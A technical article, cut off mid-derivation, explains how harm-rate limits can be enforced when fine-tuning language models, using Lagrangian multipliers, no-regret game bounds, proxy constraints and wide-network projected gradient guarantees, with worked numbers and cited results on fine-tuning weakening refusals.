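# Enforcing harm-rate limits in language model fine-tuning: what Lagrangian, no-regret and projected-gradient guarantees promise

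## What is a harm-rate limit, and why is it hard to train under?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers. Developers usually start with a chat model that its makers have already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that those refusals depend on, so a model can get better at its job and also start answering dangerous requests it used to refuse.

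A harm-rate limit is a ceiling on how often a model gives harmful replies. The developer picks a number, say 1%, and looks for the model that does the job best while giving harmful replies at most 1% of the time. This is a constrained optimisation problem, in which one quantity should be as good as possible while another stays within bounds. Theorists have proved that certain training procedures come close to solving such problems, even for neural networks. Much of that work grew out of fairness rules for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse), and it has only recently been extended to language models.

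### Defining the rate

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over replies. For a prompt x, a model with weights θ gives each possible reply y a probability π(y | x; θ), the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). A judge, human or automatic, supplies a harm indicator h(x, y), which equals 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm rate is the average of that indicator:

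H(θ) = E[h(x, y)], with x drawn from P and y drawn from π(· | x; θ)

Here E means the average and P is the distribution of prompts. Let f(θ) be the task loss, the training error on the job itself, and let α be the harm limit. The developer's problem is then:

minimise f(θ) subject to H(θ) ≤ α

The inequality is the constraint, and weights that meet it are feasible.

H is a definite number only once the developer has chosen P, the sampling method and the judge. The choice of P alone can change it a hundredfold. A model that complies with 40% of harmful requests has a harm rate of 40% if P contains only harmful requests, and 0.4% if one prompt in a hundred is harmful and the rest draw harmless replies. Sampling matters too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) put the same 440 unsafe prompts to the same models five times and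 got a different score each time, with a wider spread for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. A higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, raised the average harm score for the Llama models they tested but made no visible difference for the Mistral models.

The judge can also mislabel answers that don't address the prompt. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used automatic judge, labelled many of those letters unsafe.

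The averaging in H is itself a concession. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, an early attempt to build a safety constraint into language-model training, started from the demand that every reply to every prompt be safe. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an average over prompts and sampled replies. (Their average is of a learned model's harm score, which is not quite the same thing as a rate.)

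### What fine-tuning does to it

Harm-rate limits matter mainly because fine-tuning can raise the harm rate even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this early on, and the recent evidence is much broader. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five benign datasets, and tested each version on 288 harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

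Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After 200 training steps on 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. A developer with a 1% limit on this set of prompts could therefore start below the limit and finish at more than 30 times it. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions left the rate between 0.3% and 1.4%.

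Avoiding certain datasets is not a dependable remedy, because the same dataset can affect different models, and even repeated runs, differently. The mathematics problems were harmless to the other models but raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up to 26 points apart. The damage also comes early. In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps.

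Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the internal states of each original model and found that the frozen probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned models still represent the distinction, even though they refuse less. This gives some reason to hope that weights with a low harm rate and good task performance exist, but it doesn't prove it.

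Other results are mixed. Fraser and colleagues found that harm rose substantially in every combination of two models and two instruction datasets. The rise was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content caused the rise, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm mostly rose in the first epochs (passes through the data) and then fell back, leaving their two 8-billion-weight models about as harmful as they began. Their training tasks had checkable answers, like the mathematics and medical questions that did little damage in most of the models above, and this probably explains part of the disagreement. Either way, a developer cannot tell the final harm rate from the training data, so the training problem has to include that rate.

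### Fixed penalties and adjustable multipliers

The obvious way to train under a harm-rate limit α is to add harm to the loss with a fixed weight c and minimise f(θ) + c·H(θ), but this formula doesn't include α. The weight c sets how much task performance is worth giving up for each point of harm avoided. For a given c, the resulting harm rate depends on the model, the data and the scale of f.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how awkward it can be to meet a requirement by tuning a penalty weight. They trained a small classifier, required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or below, while the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A finer search might well have hit 70%, as they concede, but each try requires a full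 training run.

Their alternative uses the Lagrangian, which adds the violation of the limit, H(θ) − α, to the loss:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ(H(θ) − α), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is now a multiplier that moves during training. The developer trains the weights for a while to lower L, measures the harm rate, and then updates λ:

new λ = Π(λ + η(H(θ) − α))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point v to the nearest point in an allowed set S, so Π(v) is the u in S that minimises ‖u − v‖. The multiplier's allowed set runs from 0 to a cap R, so projection clips the multiplier, setting negative values to 0 and values above R to R.

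Suppose α = 1%, η = 50, R = 10 and λ starts at 0. Before each update, the developer samples 500 replies and counts the harmful ones. The counts in this example are invented.

| Update | Harmful replies in 500 | Measured H | H − α | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5.0% | 0.040 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.0% | 0.020 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6% | −0.004 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

After the first update, cutting the harm rate by one percentage point offsets a 0.02 increase in task loss. This is too little to bring the rate below the limit, so the offset rises to 0.03, then falls once the rate is below the limit. If the rate had stayed at 5%, λ would have risen by 2 at each update and reached its cap at the fifth. Setting η to zero keeps λ constant, which restores the fixed penalty.

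In the classification test, Ramirez and colleagues met the 70% target with 15 of 20 step sizes, drawn from the same grid of values as the penalty weights. At the target, their classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed penalty. For language models, Dai and colleagues compared an adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and preferred its balance of helpfulness and harmlessness to that of all seven. Over three rounds of their method, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used newly trained scoring models and the later rounds added new adversarial prompts.

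One reasonable way to keep a fixed weight c is to penalise only harm above the limit α, by minimising f(θ) + c·max(0, H(θ) − α). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty of this kind to a cost model's average score. It proves that the excess is at most ε if the weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, because the penalty for any larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. The bound applies to an exact optimum of the penalised problem, but nobody knows how to certify that fine-tuning has reached one. The paper's experiments use a moderate weight instead of the one in the theorem.

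### Three obstacles

The update rule resembles a thermostat, but proving that it settles at the limit is difficult because the harm indicator gives no usable gradient, the network is non-convex in its weights, and the developer can only estimate H from samples.

Training works by gradients: it computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, and steps downhill. The harm indicator is flat. Nudge the weights slightly and a harmless reply is still harmless, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and at the few points where the label flips it does not exist. (If the model samples its replies, H as a whole does change smoothly with the weights, and reinforcement learning can estimate the slope by trial and error. In the simplest version of that estimate, though, only harmful replies contribute, which at a 1% rate means one in a hundred.)

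The usual answer is a surrogate, a smooth function s that lies above the indicator:

h(x, y) ≤ s(x, y) for every prompt and reply

If the average of s is below α, then so is H. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply surrogates of this type to language models, using them to limit how much fine-tuning worsens the model's fit to known safe replies. These surrogates make training overly cautious, because a reply just on the harmless side of the line can count as nearly a whole violation. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, limit this effect by using the surrogate only for the weight update, which needs a gradient. The multiplier update needs only the value of H, so λ can be updated from the true count of harmful replies, as in the table.

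Non-convexity is the deeper problem. A function is convex if it never rises above the straight line between two of its points:

f(tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂) ≤ t·f(θ₁) + (1 − t)·f(θ₂), for t between 0 and 1

If f and H are both convex, then under mild conditions there is a multiplier for which the best feasible weights also minimise the Lagrangian. But neural networks are not convex in their weights. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) notes that for language models, the weights that minimise the Lagrangian need not solve the original problem, even at the best multiplier.

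A toy case from Ramirez and colleagues shows what can happen. There is one weight x, between 0 and π/2, with loss cos x and constraint sin x ≤ 0.5. The best feasible choice is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. But for any multiplier below 1 the Lagrangian is lowest at x = π/2, which breaks the limit badly, and for any multiplier above 1 it is lowest at x = 0, which wastes the whole allowance. A multiplier that reacts to violations will swing between the two, and plain gradient updates do not converge here either. (They do with a damping term added.)

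Yet the swinging is not useless. Half the time at each end gives an average constraint value of exactly 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, better than the best single choice. This is why the theory so often gives up on where training ends and studies the whole sequence of weights, and why its guarantees tend to attach to a checkpoint mixture, a system that picks one of several saved models at random for each input. The yardstick for a sequence is regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best single fixed choice in hindsight:

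Regret(T) = Σ L(θₜ, λₜ) − min over θ of Σ L(θ, λₜ), summing over steps t = 1 to T

A procedure is no-regret if Regret(T)/T falls to zero as T grows. The multiplier also has a regret, with the signs reversed because its updates increase L.

Sampling noise is the simplest obstacle, and it is a serious one at low limits. If a model's true harm rate is exactly 1%, a minibatch of 64 replies will contain no harmful replies about 53% of the time, giving a measured rate of 0%. Otherwise, the measured rate will be at least 1.6%. Larger samples reduce the noise only slowly. A model with a true rate of 1.2% would still appear to meet the limit about 15% of the time by producing 3 or fewer harmful replies in 500, the result in the third row of the table. Entesari and Fazlyab note that this noise can make their method violate a constraint it would satisfy with exact values, and they suggest training against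 a slightly tighter limit as a buffer.

### What a proof would let a developer say

With all this in the way, theorists aim for near-feasibility, which allows a stated excess ε over the limit:

H(θ) ≤ α + ε

Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, proved a result of this kind for neural networks. If the network is wide enough, ordinary gradient steps, each followed by a projection that keeps the weights within a distance D of their starting point, lead to a solution that is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the constraints. Their network is a two-layer classifier, which is very different from a language model.

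If a theorem like that covered a fine-tuned language model, the model's developer could say that the deployed system's harm rate is at most α + ε for prompts from P, under stated sampling settings and according to a stated judge. With α = 1% and ε = 0.1 percentage points, that means no more than 11 harmful replies per 1,000 on average, a limit to which a customer or regulator could hold the developer. With ε = 20 points, the theorem would still be true, but the limit would be 21%, which is too loose to be useful. The question is whether any existing proof gives such a guarantee for a real language model, with an ε that is computable and small compared with α.

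## How does a game between two players enforce a limit?

Training with a moving multiplier uses two opposing update rules. One changes the weights θ to lower the Lagrangian, L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ(H(θ) − α), and the other changes the multiplier λ to raise it. Game theory treats the two rules as players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In their paper on two-player games, Cotter and colleagues used this view to bound how far a trained system can exceed its limits, even when the model is non-convex. Their theorem covers constrained problems in general, not only the classifiers they had in mind, so it can be applied directly to a harm rate.

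### When no pair of choices is stable

A pure equilibrium is the obvious place for such a game to end. It consists of one θ and one λ such that neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. Convex problems have a pure equilibrium under general conditions, and the equilibrium θ solves the original problem, but non-convex problems may not have one.

Cotter and colleagues give a small counterexample with two weights confined to a rectangle. The task loss is strictly concave, like a dome, and three linear constraints mark out a triangle of allowed points. Adding multiples of linear constraints only tilts the dome, and a tilted dome over a rectangle is still lowest at one of the four corners. Every corner lies outside the triangle. So whatever the multipliers are, the weight player picks a corner that breaks a constraint. The multiplier player then raises the multiplier on that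 constraint until a different corner becomes the lowest, and the chase starts again. (A low multiplier cap R can stop the chase, but only by pinning the multiplier at R while the weights sit at a forbidden corner.)

Something similar may happen in real training. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a longer companion paper, describes training a network with 10 hidden units to predict reoffending, with limits on how much its predictions could favour or disfavour particular groups. The network's error and its violations of the limits oscillated during training. A missing equilibrium could explain the oscillation, but so could badly chosen step sizes.

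If the players choose probabilities instead of single values, the average Lagrangian is linear in those probabilities, however irregular L is as a function of the weights. Under general conditions, this is enough for an equilibrium to exist. The cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues has one at λ = 1. The Lagrangian is then cos x + sin x − 0.5, which equals 0.5 at both ends of the range and is higher everywhere in between, so the weight player loses nothing by mixing the two ends. An equal mix meets the limit exactly, so the multiplier player gains nothing by changing λ.

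For a language model, the distribution is a mixture of checkpoints, and its harm rate is the average of their harm rates. If two checkpoints with rates of 0.2% and 1.8% are used equally often, the system has a rate of 1%. The system as a whole meets a 1% limit, although the worse checkpoint still answers half the prompts.

### From regret to a bound on violations

The main theorem of Cotter and colleagues shows that low regret bounds the average violation. The proof for a single harm limit is short enough to give in full.

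Suppose training produces weights θ₁, …, θ_T and multipliers λ₁, …, λ_T. Let F be the average task loss of the T checkpoints, V the average of H(θₜ) − α, and λ̄ the average multiplier. Then V is the amount by which the mixture's harm rate exceeds the limit. Let ε be a bound on the two players' average regrets added together. What the players actually scored, the average of L(θₜ, λₜ), appears in one regret with a plus sign and in the other with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is an inequality that holds for every choice of weights θ and every multiplier λ between 0 and R:

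F + λV − f(θ) − λ̄(H(θ) − α) ≤ ε

Everything else comes from substituting particular values of θ and λ.

To bound the task loss, set λ = 0 and let θ be the best feasible weights. Then H(θ) − α is zero or negative, which makes the last term on the left zero or positive. Dropping that term gives F ≤ f(θ) + ε, so the mixture's task loss is at most ε above the lowest task loss of any single feasible model.

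To bound the violation, apply the inequality with θ equal to each checkpoint in turn and average the results. The task losses cancel, leaving (λ − λ̄)V ≤ ε. Now set λ = R:

V ≤ ε / (R − λ̄)

A constant multiplier of R would have scored (R − λ̄)V more than the multipliers that training used. Low regret means that no constant multiplier would have scored much more, so either V is small or λ̄ is close to R. If λ̄ equals R, the bound does not limit V, as happens in the dome example when the multiplier is stuck at its cap.

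A margin rules this out. Suppose some available model has a harm rate of at most α − γ. Set θ to that model and λ to 0, and let B be the range of the task loss, so that F − f(θ) is at least −B. The inequality becomes −B + λ̄γ ≤ ε, or:

λ̄ ≤ (ε + B) / γ

A cap well above this value guarantees that R exceeds λ̄. The same formulas hold for several limits if every limit has the margin γ and λ̄ stands for the sum of the average multipliers (‖λ̄‖ in the paper).

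### How small can the excess be?

We still need to find ε. Cotter and colleagues assume an optimiser that, given any multiplier λ, returns weights whose Lagrangian is within ρ of the lowest possible value. The player that chooses the weights therefore has an average regret of at most ρ.

The multiplier player takes projected gradient steps of size η, as in the update rule already described. Compare its multipliers with any fixed λ\*. Whenever λₜ scores worse than λ\* would have, the update moves λₜ towards λ\*, apart from an overshoot that depends on η². The total distance available is at most R, so the player cannot go on losing ground for ever. Adding up the squared distances gives an average regret of at most R²/(2ηT) + ηB_Δ²/2, where B_Δ is the largest possible size of H(θ) − α. A small η makes the first term large because λ adjusts slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because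 λ overshoots. The paper's choice, η = R/(B_Δ√(2T)), leads to:

ε = ρ + R·B_Δ·√(2/T)

A harm limit makes these formulas demanding, because a rate cannot fall below zero and so γ can never exceed α. The full margin is at least plausible for a language model, since one that refuses everything has a harm rate of about zero. Take α = γ = 1%, a task loss rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (so B = 1), B_Δ = 1 and a perfect optimiser (ρ = 0). With a cap of R = 220 and T = 8 million steps:

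ε = 220 × √(2 / 8,000,000) = 0.11

λ̄ ≤ (0.11 + 1) / 0.01 = 111

V ≤ 0.11 / (220 − 111) ≈ 0.001

The mixture's harm rate is therefore at most about 1.1%, which is 0.1 percentage points above the limit. A developer would want this kind of guarantee, but it is fragile, as changing one input at a time shows.

| Change | ε | Bound on λ̄ | Bound on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 111 | 0.10 points |
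| Margin γ = 0.5% | 0.11 | 222 | None, since 222 exceeds R |
| Cap R = 10 | 0.005 | 100.5 | None, since 100.5 exceeds R |
| Optimiser error ρ = 0.11 | 0.22 | 122 | 0.22 points |
| T = 80,000 steps | 1.1 | 210 | 11 points |

Raising the cap to 440 brings the excess in the smaller-margin case back to about 0.11 points, but it also doubles ε, which weakens the guarantee on task loss. That guarantee is already loose at an ε of 0.11, which means the mixture may give up 11% of the whole range of the task loss compared with the best feasible model. Stricter limits require a higher cap and more steps. For α = 0.1% and an excess of 0.01 points, the same calculation gives a cap of 2,200 and 800 million steps.

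These are worst-case figures, and actual training may do much better. In the companion paper, Cotter and colleagues call it an open question how tight their bounds are, including whether the error must shrink as slowly as 1/√T.

The margin is not strictly necessary. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) sets up nearly the same game for fairness rules, except that the multiplier player updates its weights by multiplication instead of addition. The paper bounds the excess by (1 + 2ε)/R plus a statistical error, where ε is now the most that either player could gain by changing its choice. Setting λ = R and θ to the best feasible model in the inequality above gives a similar bound, V ≤ (B + ε)/R. Some feasible model must exist, but it can sit exactly at the limit.

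A limit can be enforced without the margin, but this requires a higher cap. A cap of R = 220 then guarantees only that the excess is at most about 0.5 points. Guaranteeing at most 0.1 points takes a cap of 1,110 and, for the same ε of 0.11, about 200 million steps, so the margin is worth having.

Agarwal and colleagues' bound includes a statistical error term because they measure their constraints on a finite dataset. This error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Cotter and colleagues treat the constraint values as exactly known, so their theorem has no such term. A developer who estimates H from samples would have to add one.

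### The perfect optimiser

Each of the 8 million steps in the example is a full optimisation. The developer fixes λ, finds weights that minimise f + λH over every model the network can represent, measures the harm rate, changes λ and starts again. The theorem's step size here is η = 0.055, so a model with a 5% harm rate would raise λ by only 0.0022 per step. The steps have to run in sequence, because each depends on the λ from the one before, so if one fine-tuning run took an hour, 8 million would take about 900 years.

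Finding the global minimum is a bigger difficulty than time, because nobody knows how to do it for a large neural network, or how to check that a training run has come close. The theorem assumes an optimiser that can do this, which Cotter and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. When λ is 110, a harm rate 0.1 percentage points higher than necessary adds 0.11 to the Lagrangian, and an error of that size more than doubled the excess in the table. An optimiser accurate enough for the theorem must therefore already control the harm rate about as finely as the theorem guarantees.

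The assumption was more natural in the setting of Agarwal and colleagues, where the weight player trains an ordinary classifier with different penalties for different mistakes. Standard software can do this for simple models. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets, and could usually remove most of the disparity between groups with little loss of accuracy.

In practice, people replace the theorem's perfect optimiser with an ordinary training run. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), for example, uses a game between a "learner" and a "regulator" to allocate storage bins in warehouses. The learner is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the regulator adjusts multipliers by projected gradient steps, and the procedure ends by picking the best single policy.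 Nothing ensures that the learner finds a near-optimal policy for each set of multipliers.

One useful fact survives without the optimiser. Unless the cap clips it, each update raises λ by at least η(H(θₜ) − α), since the only other clipping is at zero and pushes λ up. If λ starts at 0 and never hits the cap, adding up the updates gives:

V ≤ (final λ) / (ηT)

In the earlier three-update example with η = 50, the final multiplier λ was 2.8. Dividing this by 150, which is η times the number of updates, gives 1.87 points, the average of the three measured violations. After 1,000 such updates with λ always below 10, the average measured violation would be under 0.02 points, no matter how badly the optimiser had worked.

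This check can only be made after training. If the weights fail to respond to the multiplier, λ climbs to its cap and the bound no longer applies. With a perfect optimiser, we can guarantee before training starts that the average excess will be small and the task loss will be near its best. The proof needs only low regret from the weight player, which a perfect optimiser provides. Chen and colleagues get it from projected gradient steps instead, for sufficiently wide networks.

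### A surrogate for one player only

The weight player needs a surrogate to take gradient steps. If both players use the surrogate, the theory above still applies, but the game limits only the surrogate's average. Cotter and colleagues therefore give the surrogate to the weight player alone and call it a proxy constraint.

Write S(θ) for the average of the surrogate, so that S(θ) ≥ H(θ). Instead of a multiplier with a cap, this version has a share μ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the total weight that goes to the task loss:

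- the weight player minimises μ·f(θ) + (1 − μ)(S(θ) − α)
- the multiplier player maximises (1 − μ)(H(θ) − α)

The ratio (1 − μ)/μ acts as the multiplier λ, so a share of μ = 0.01 corresponds to λ = 99. The multiplier player does better with a lower μ when the harm rate is above the limit, and with a higher μ when the rate is below it.

The players now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In general, no known algorithm efficiently finds an equilibrium in which neither player can improve. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, in which the weight player has low ordinary regret and the multiplier player has low swap regret. Swap regret compares a player's choices with a rule for moving weight around, such as giving the harm limit whatever share went to the task loss, rather than with a single fixed choice.

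That swap would have raised the multiplier player's average score by the average of μₜ(H(θₜ) − α), so this average is at most the swap regret, ε_λ. The deployed mixture picks each checkpoint with probability proportional to its μₜ, so checkpoints from periods when most of the weight was on harm count for less. Dividing by the average share μ̄ shows that the mixture's harm rate exceeds α by at most ε_λ/μ̄. This bound applies to the true harm rate, even though every gradient came from the surrogate.

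With one harm limit, the swap moves the task loss's weight to harm, which then has all the weight. This is the same as a fixed choice, so ordinary regret would be enough for this step. The distinction between swap regret and ordinary regret matters when there are several limits, say one for dangerous instructions and another for harassment. A swap can then move the task loss's weight to the first limit and leave the second limit's weight in place, and no fixed choice has the same effect.

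Using the surrogate still weakens the guarantee on task loss. The theorem compares the mixture's task loss with that of the best model whose surrogate average is below the limit. That model may be much worse than the best model whose true harm rate is below α. The margin must also hold for the surrogate. If even a model that refuses everything has a surrogate average of 2%, no model satisfies a surrogate limit of 1%, and the theorem does not guarantee in advance that μ̄ will be large enough to be useful.

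Even with a full 1% margin the numbers are forbidding. The companion paper gives a convergence rate for a version with a perfect optimiser, and by that rate an excess of 0.1 points takes about 57 billion steps. (This isn't directly comparable with 8 million, because it also brings the task loss within 0.001 of the comparison model's, instead of 0.11.)

Experiments are more encouraging about the idea itself. Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They required the model to recognise high earners in each of four groups at a rate at least 95% of that for high earners overall. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short without constraints. Both constrained systems are mixtures of 100 saved models.

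| Training method | Test error | Women, relative to overall rate | Black people, relative to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate for weights only | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |

When both players used the surrogate, the model went further than the limit required and lost accuracy. It kept nearly all its accuracy when only the player choosing the weights used the surrogate, but it narrowly missed the limit.

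The results on the companion paper's seven datasets are less clear. In one, a small network had to decide whether two listings described the same business, under 19 limits. Using the surrogate for both players gave a test error of 25.4% and a worst violation of 2.8 points, against 19.8% and 9.0 points when only the weight player used it. Both systems met every limit on the training data. Cotter and colleagues judged that the test results overall were inconclusive, but they still advise against giving the surrogate to both players. They also found little practical benefit from swap regret. The simpler ordinary-regret method usually gave slightly smaller violations and slightly higher error, and was clearly worse on only one dataset.

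All these experiments updated the weights with ordinary gradient steps. The proof for proxy constraints covers such steps only when the task loss and the surrogate are convex in the weights, which holds for the linear census model but not for a neural network. Cotter and colleagues recommend the same steps for non-convex models but acknowledge that they come with no guarantee.

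## How does projected gradient descent remove the need for a perfect optimiser?

Chen and colleagues provide the missing guarantee for one kind of non-convex model, a very wide neural network whose weights stay close to their starting values. Such a network is almost a linear function of its weights, so its training loss is almost convex. Gradient steps therefore have low regret, even though no single step comes near a global minimum.

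### The network and its three updates

The network has two layers. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and produces a single number:

y(θ; x) = (1/√m) Σ bᵢ · max(0, aᵢ·x), summing over units i = 1 to m

Each of the m units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, aᵢ·x. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The signs bᵢ are +1 or −1, drawn at random and never trained, so θ consists only of the input weights aᵢ. The entries of each aᵢ start as random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, which gives aᵢ a length of about 1. Because the signs are random, the m contributions largely cancel and their sum is of order √m, so dividing by √m keeps the output about the same size at any width.

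During training, the weights must stay in a ball of radius D around their random start θ⁰:

‖θ − θ⁰‖ ≤ D

If a gradient step leaves the ball, projection shortens the displacement from θ⁰ to length D.

The sign of y gives the network's decision. To give this classifier a harm rate, imagine a filter that passes a request to a chat model when y is positive and blocks it otherwise. The indicator h equals 1 when the filter passes a harmful request, and H is the share of requests for which this happens. A suitable surrogate is max(0, 1 + y) for harmful requests and zero for the rest, because it is at least 1 whenever the filter passes something harmful. (The theorem requires smooth functions, so the corner at y = −1 has to be rounded off.)

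The theorem also covers limits on curved functions of several rates, such as a cap on the sum of the squared harm rates in two languages. These are awkward to estimate from samples. A single 0-or-1 label is an unbiased estimate of a rate, but squaring the label just gives the label back, not an estimate of the squared rate. Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, dealt with this by adding an auxiliary variable ξ for each rate, and Chen and colleagues do the same. With a single harm limit, ξ acts as a working allowance, and the condition H(θ) ≤ α becomes two conditions:

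H(θ) ≤ ξ and ξ ≤ α

Each condition has its own multiplier:

L(θ, ξ, λ) = f(θ) + λ₁(ξ − α) + λ₂(H(θ) − ξ)

A plain harm limit doesn't need the extra variable, but it is the easiest case in which to see the method work. Every training step draws new samples and makes three kinds of update:

- **Weights:** θ ← Π(θ − η₁ · gradient of f + λ₂S)
- **Allowance:** ξ ← Π(ξ − η₂(λ₁ − λ₂))
- **Multipliers:** λ₁ ← Π(λ₁ + η₃(ξ − α)) and λ₂ ← Π(λ₂ + η₃(h − ξ))

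Only the update to the weights uses the surrogate average S, as in the method of Cotter and colleagues. The update to the multiplier λ₂ uses h, the true harm label of the sampled request. The projections keep θ in its ball, ξ within the range of the surrogate, and each multiplier between 0 and the cap R.

When the harm rate is above ξ, λ₂ tends to rise, which pushes the weights towards less harm but also pushes ξ up. Once ξ is above α, λ₁ rises and pushes ξ back down. Each step needs only a few gradient calculations rather than a full optimisation.

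### Why a wide network is almost linear

A ReLU unit is on for an input x if its sum aᵢ·x is positive, and off otherwise. Its contribution to the output is linear in its weights while it is on and zero while it is off, so the network stays linear in its weights unless a unit switches on or off.

This suggests comparing the network with a model in which the on-off pattern is frozen at the start:

y⁰(θ; x) = (1/√m) Σ bᵢ · 1[aᵢ⁰·x > 0] · (aᵢ·x)

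The bracket equals 1 for units that were on for x at the start and 0 for the others. The brackets stay fixed when the weights aᵢ change, so the frozen model is linear in θ. At θ⁰ it has the same output and the same gradient as the real network.

The two models drift apart only as units switch, and a unit can switch on x only if its starting sum was closer to zero than the distance its weights have moved. If a unit's weights have moved by 0.01, for instance, it cannot switch on an input where its sum started at 0.8, but it might where the sum started at 0.005. (Inputs have length at most 1, so a sum cannot change by more than the weights do.)

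Width matters because all m units share one ball. Their squared movements add up to at most D², so if they all move equally, each moves at most D/√m. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same intuition that, as the width grows, the average movement per unit shrinks to zero and the on-off pattern hardly changes. If the inputs are spread out, the share of units that start close enough to zero to switch is also of order D/√m. This share falls as the width grows, although the number of switching units can still rise.

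Each switching unit changes the output by at most 2‖aᵢ − aᵢ⁰‖/√m. Adding these changes up and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, gives:

(y − y⁰)² ≤ 4D² × (share of units that switch)

The average squared output error is therefore of order D³/√m. The gradient is simpler. One switch changes the squared length of the gradient error by at most 1/m, so the squared gradient error is at most the share of units that switch, which is of order D/√m. (Chen and colleagues give D/√m for the gradient error itself, but a bound of that size holds for its square. The final theorem is unaffected, because the output error dominates.)

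The table shows the resulting limits for D = 1, with the constant in the switching share set to 1 for illustration. Training inside this ball can change any output by at most 1.

| Width m | Share of units that switch | Output error | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Making the network a hundred times wider reduces both errors only to about a third of their size. Increasing D from 1 to 10 raises the limit on the output error about 32-fold.

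Training under these conditions is called the kernel regime. In a linear model, a gradient step on one input changes the output for another in proportion to a fixed similarity score, called a kernel. For the frozen model at infinite width, the score for inputs x₁ and x₂ is x₁·x₂ times the probability that a random unit is active for both. If both inputs have length 1, they score 1/2 when they are identical. When they are at an angle of 60 degrees, x₁·x₂ is 1/2 and the probability is 1/3, so they score 1/6. Training changes the outputs but not these scores, so the network never learns new features of its inputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this linearity may not fully explain the success of neural networks.

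The linearisation result was already known in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues follow the proof in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (2019), which has the same D³/√m bound, and *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) takes the result from Cai and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to a game, where the loss changes at every step because the multipliers change.

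### Low regret from a biased gradient

At step t, the weight player's loss is the task loss plus λ₂ times the surrogate. This loss is convex in the output y. Let Nₜ(θ) be its average over the data when the real network produces the output, and Aₜ(θ) its average when the frozen model does. Aₜ is convex in the weights because the frozen model's output is linear in them, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Nₜ is generally not convex.

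To measure regret, compare the weights θₜ that training used with any fixed θ in the ball:

Nₜ(θₜ) − Nₜ(θ) = [Nₜ(θₜ) − Aₜ(θₜ)] + [Aₜ(θₜ) − Aₜ(θ)] + [Aₜ(θ) − Nₜ(θ)]

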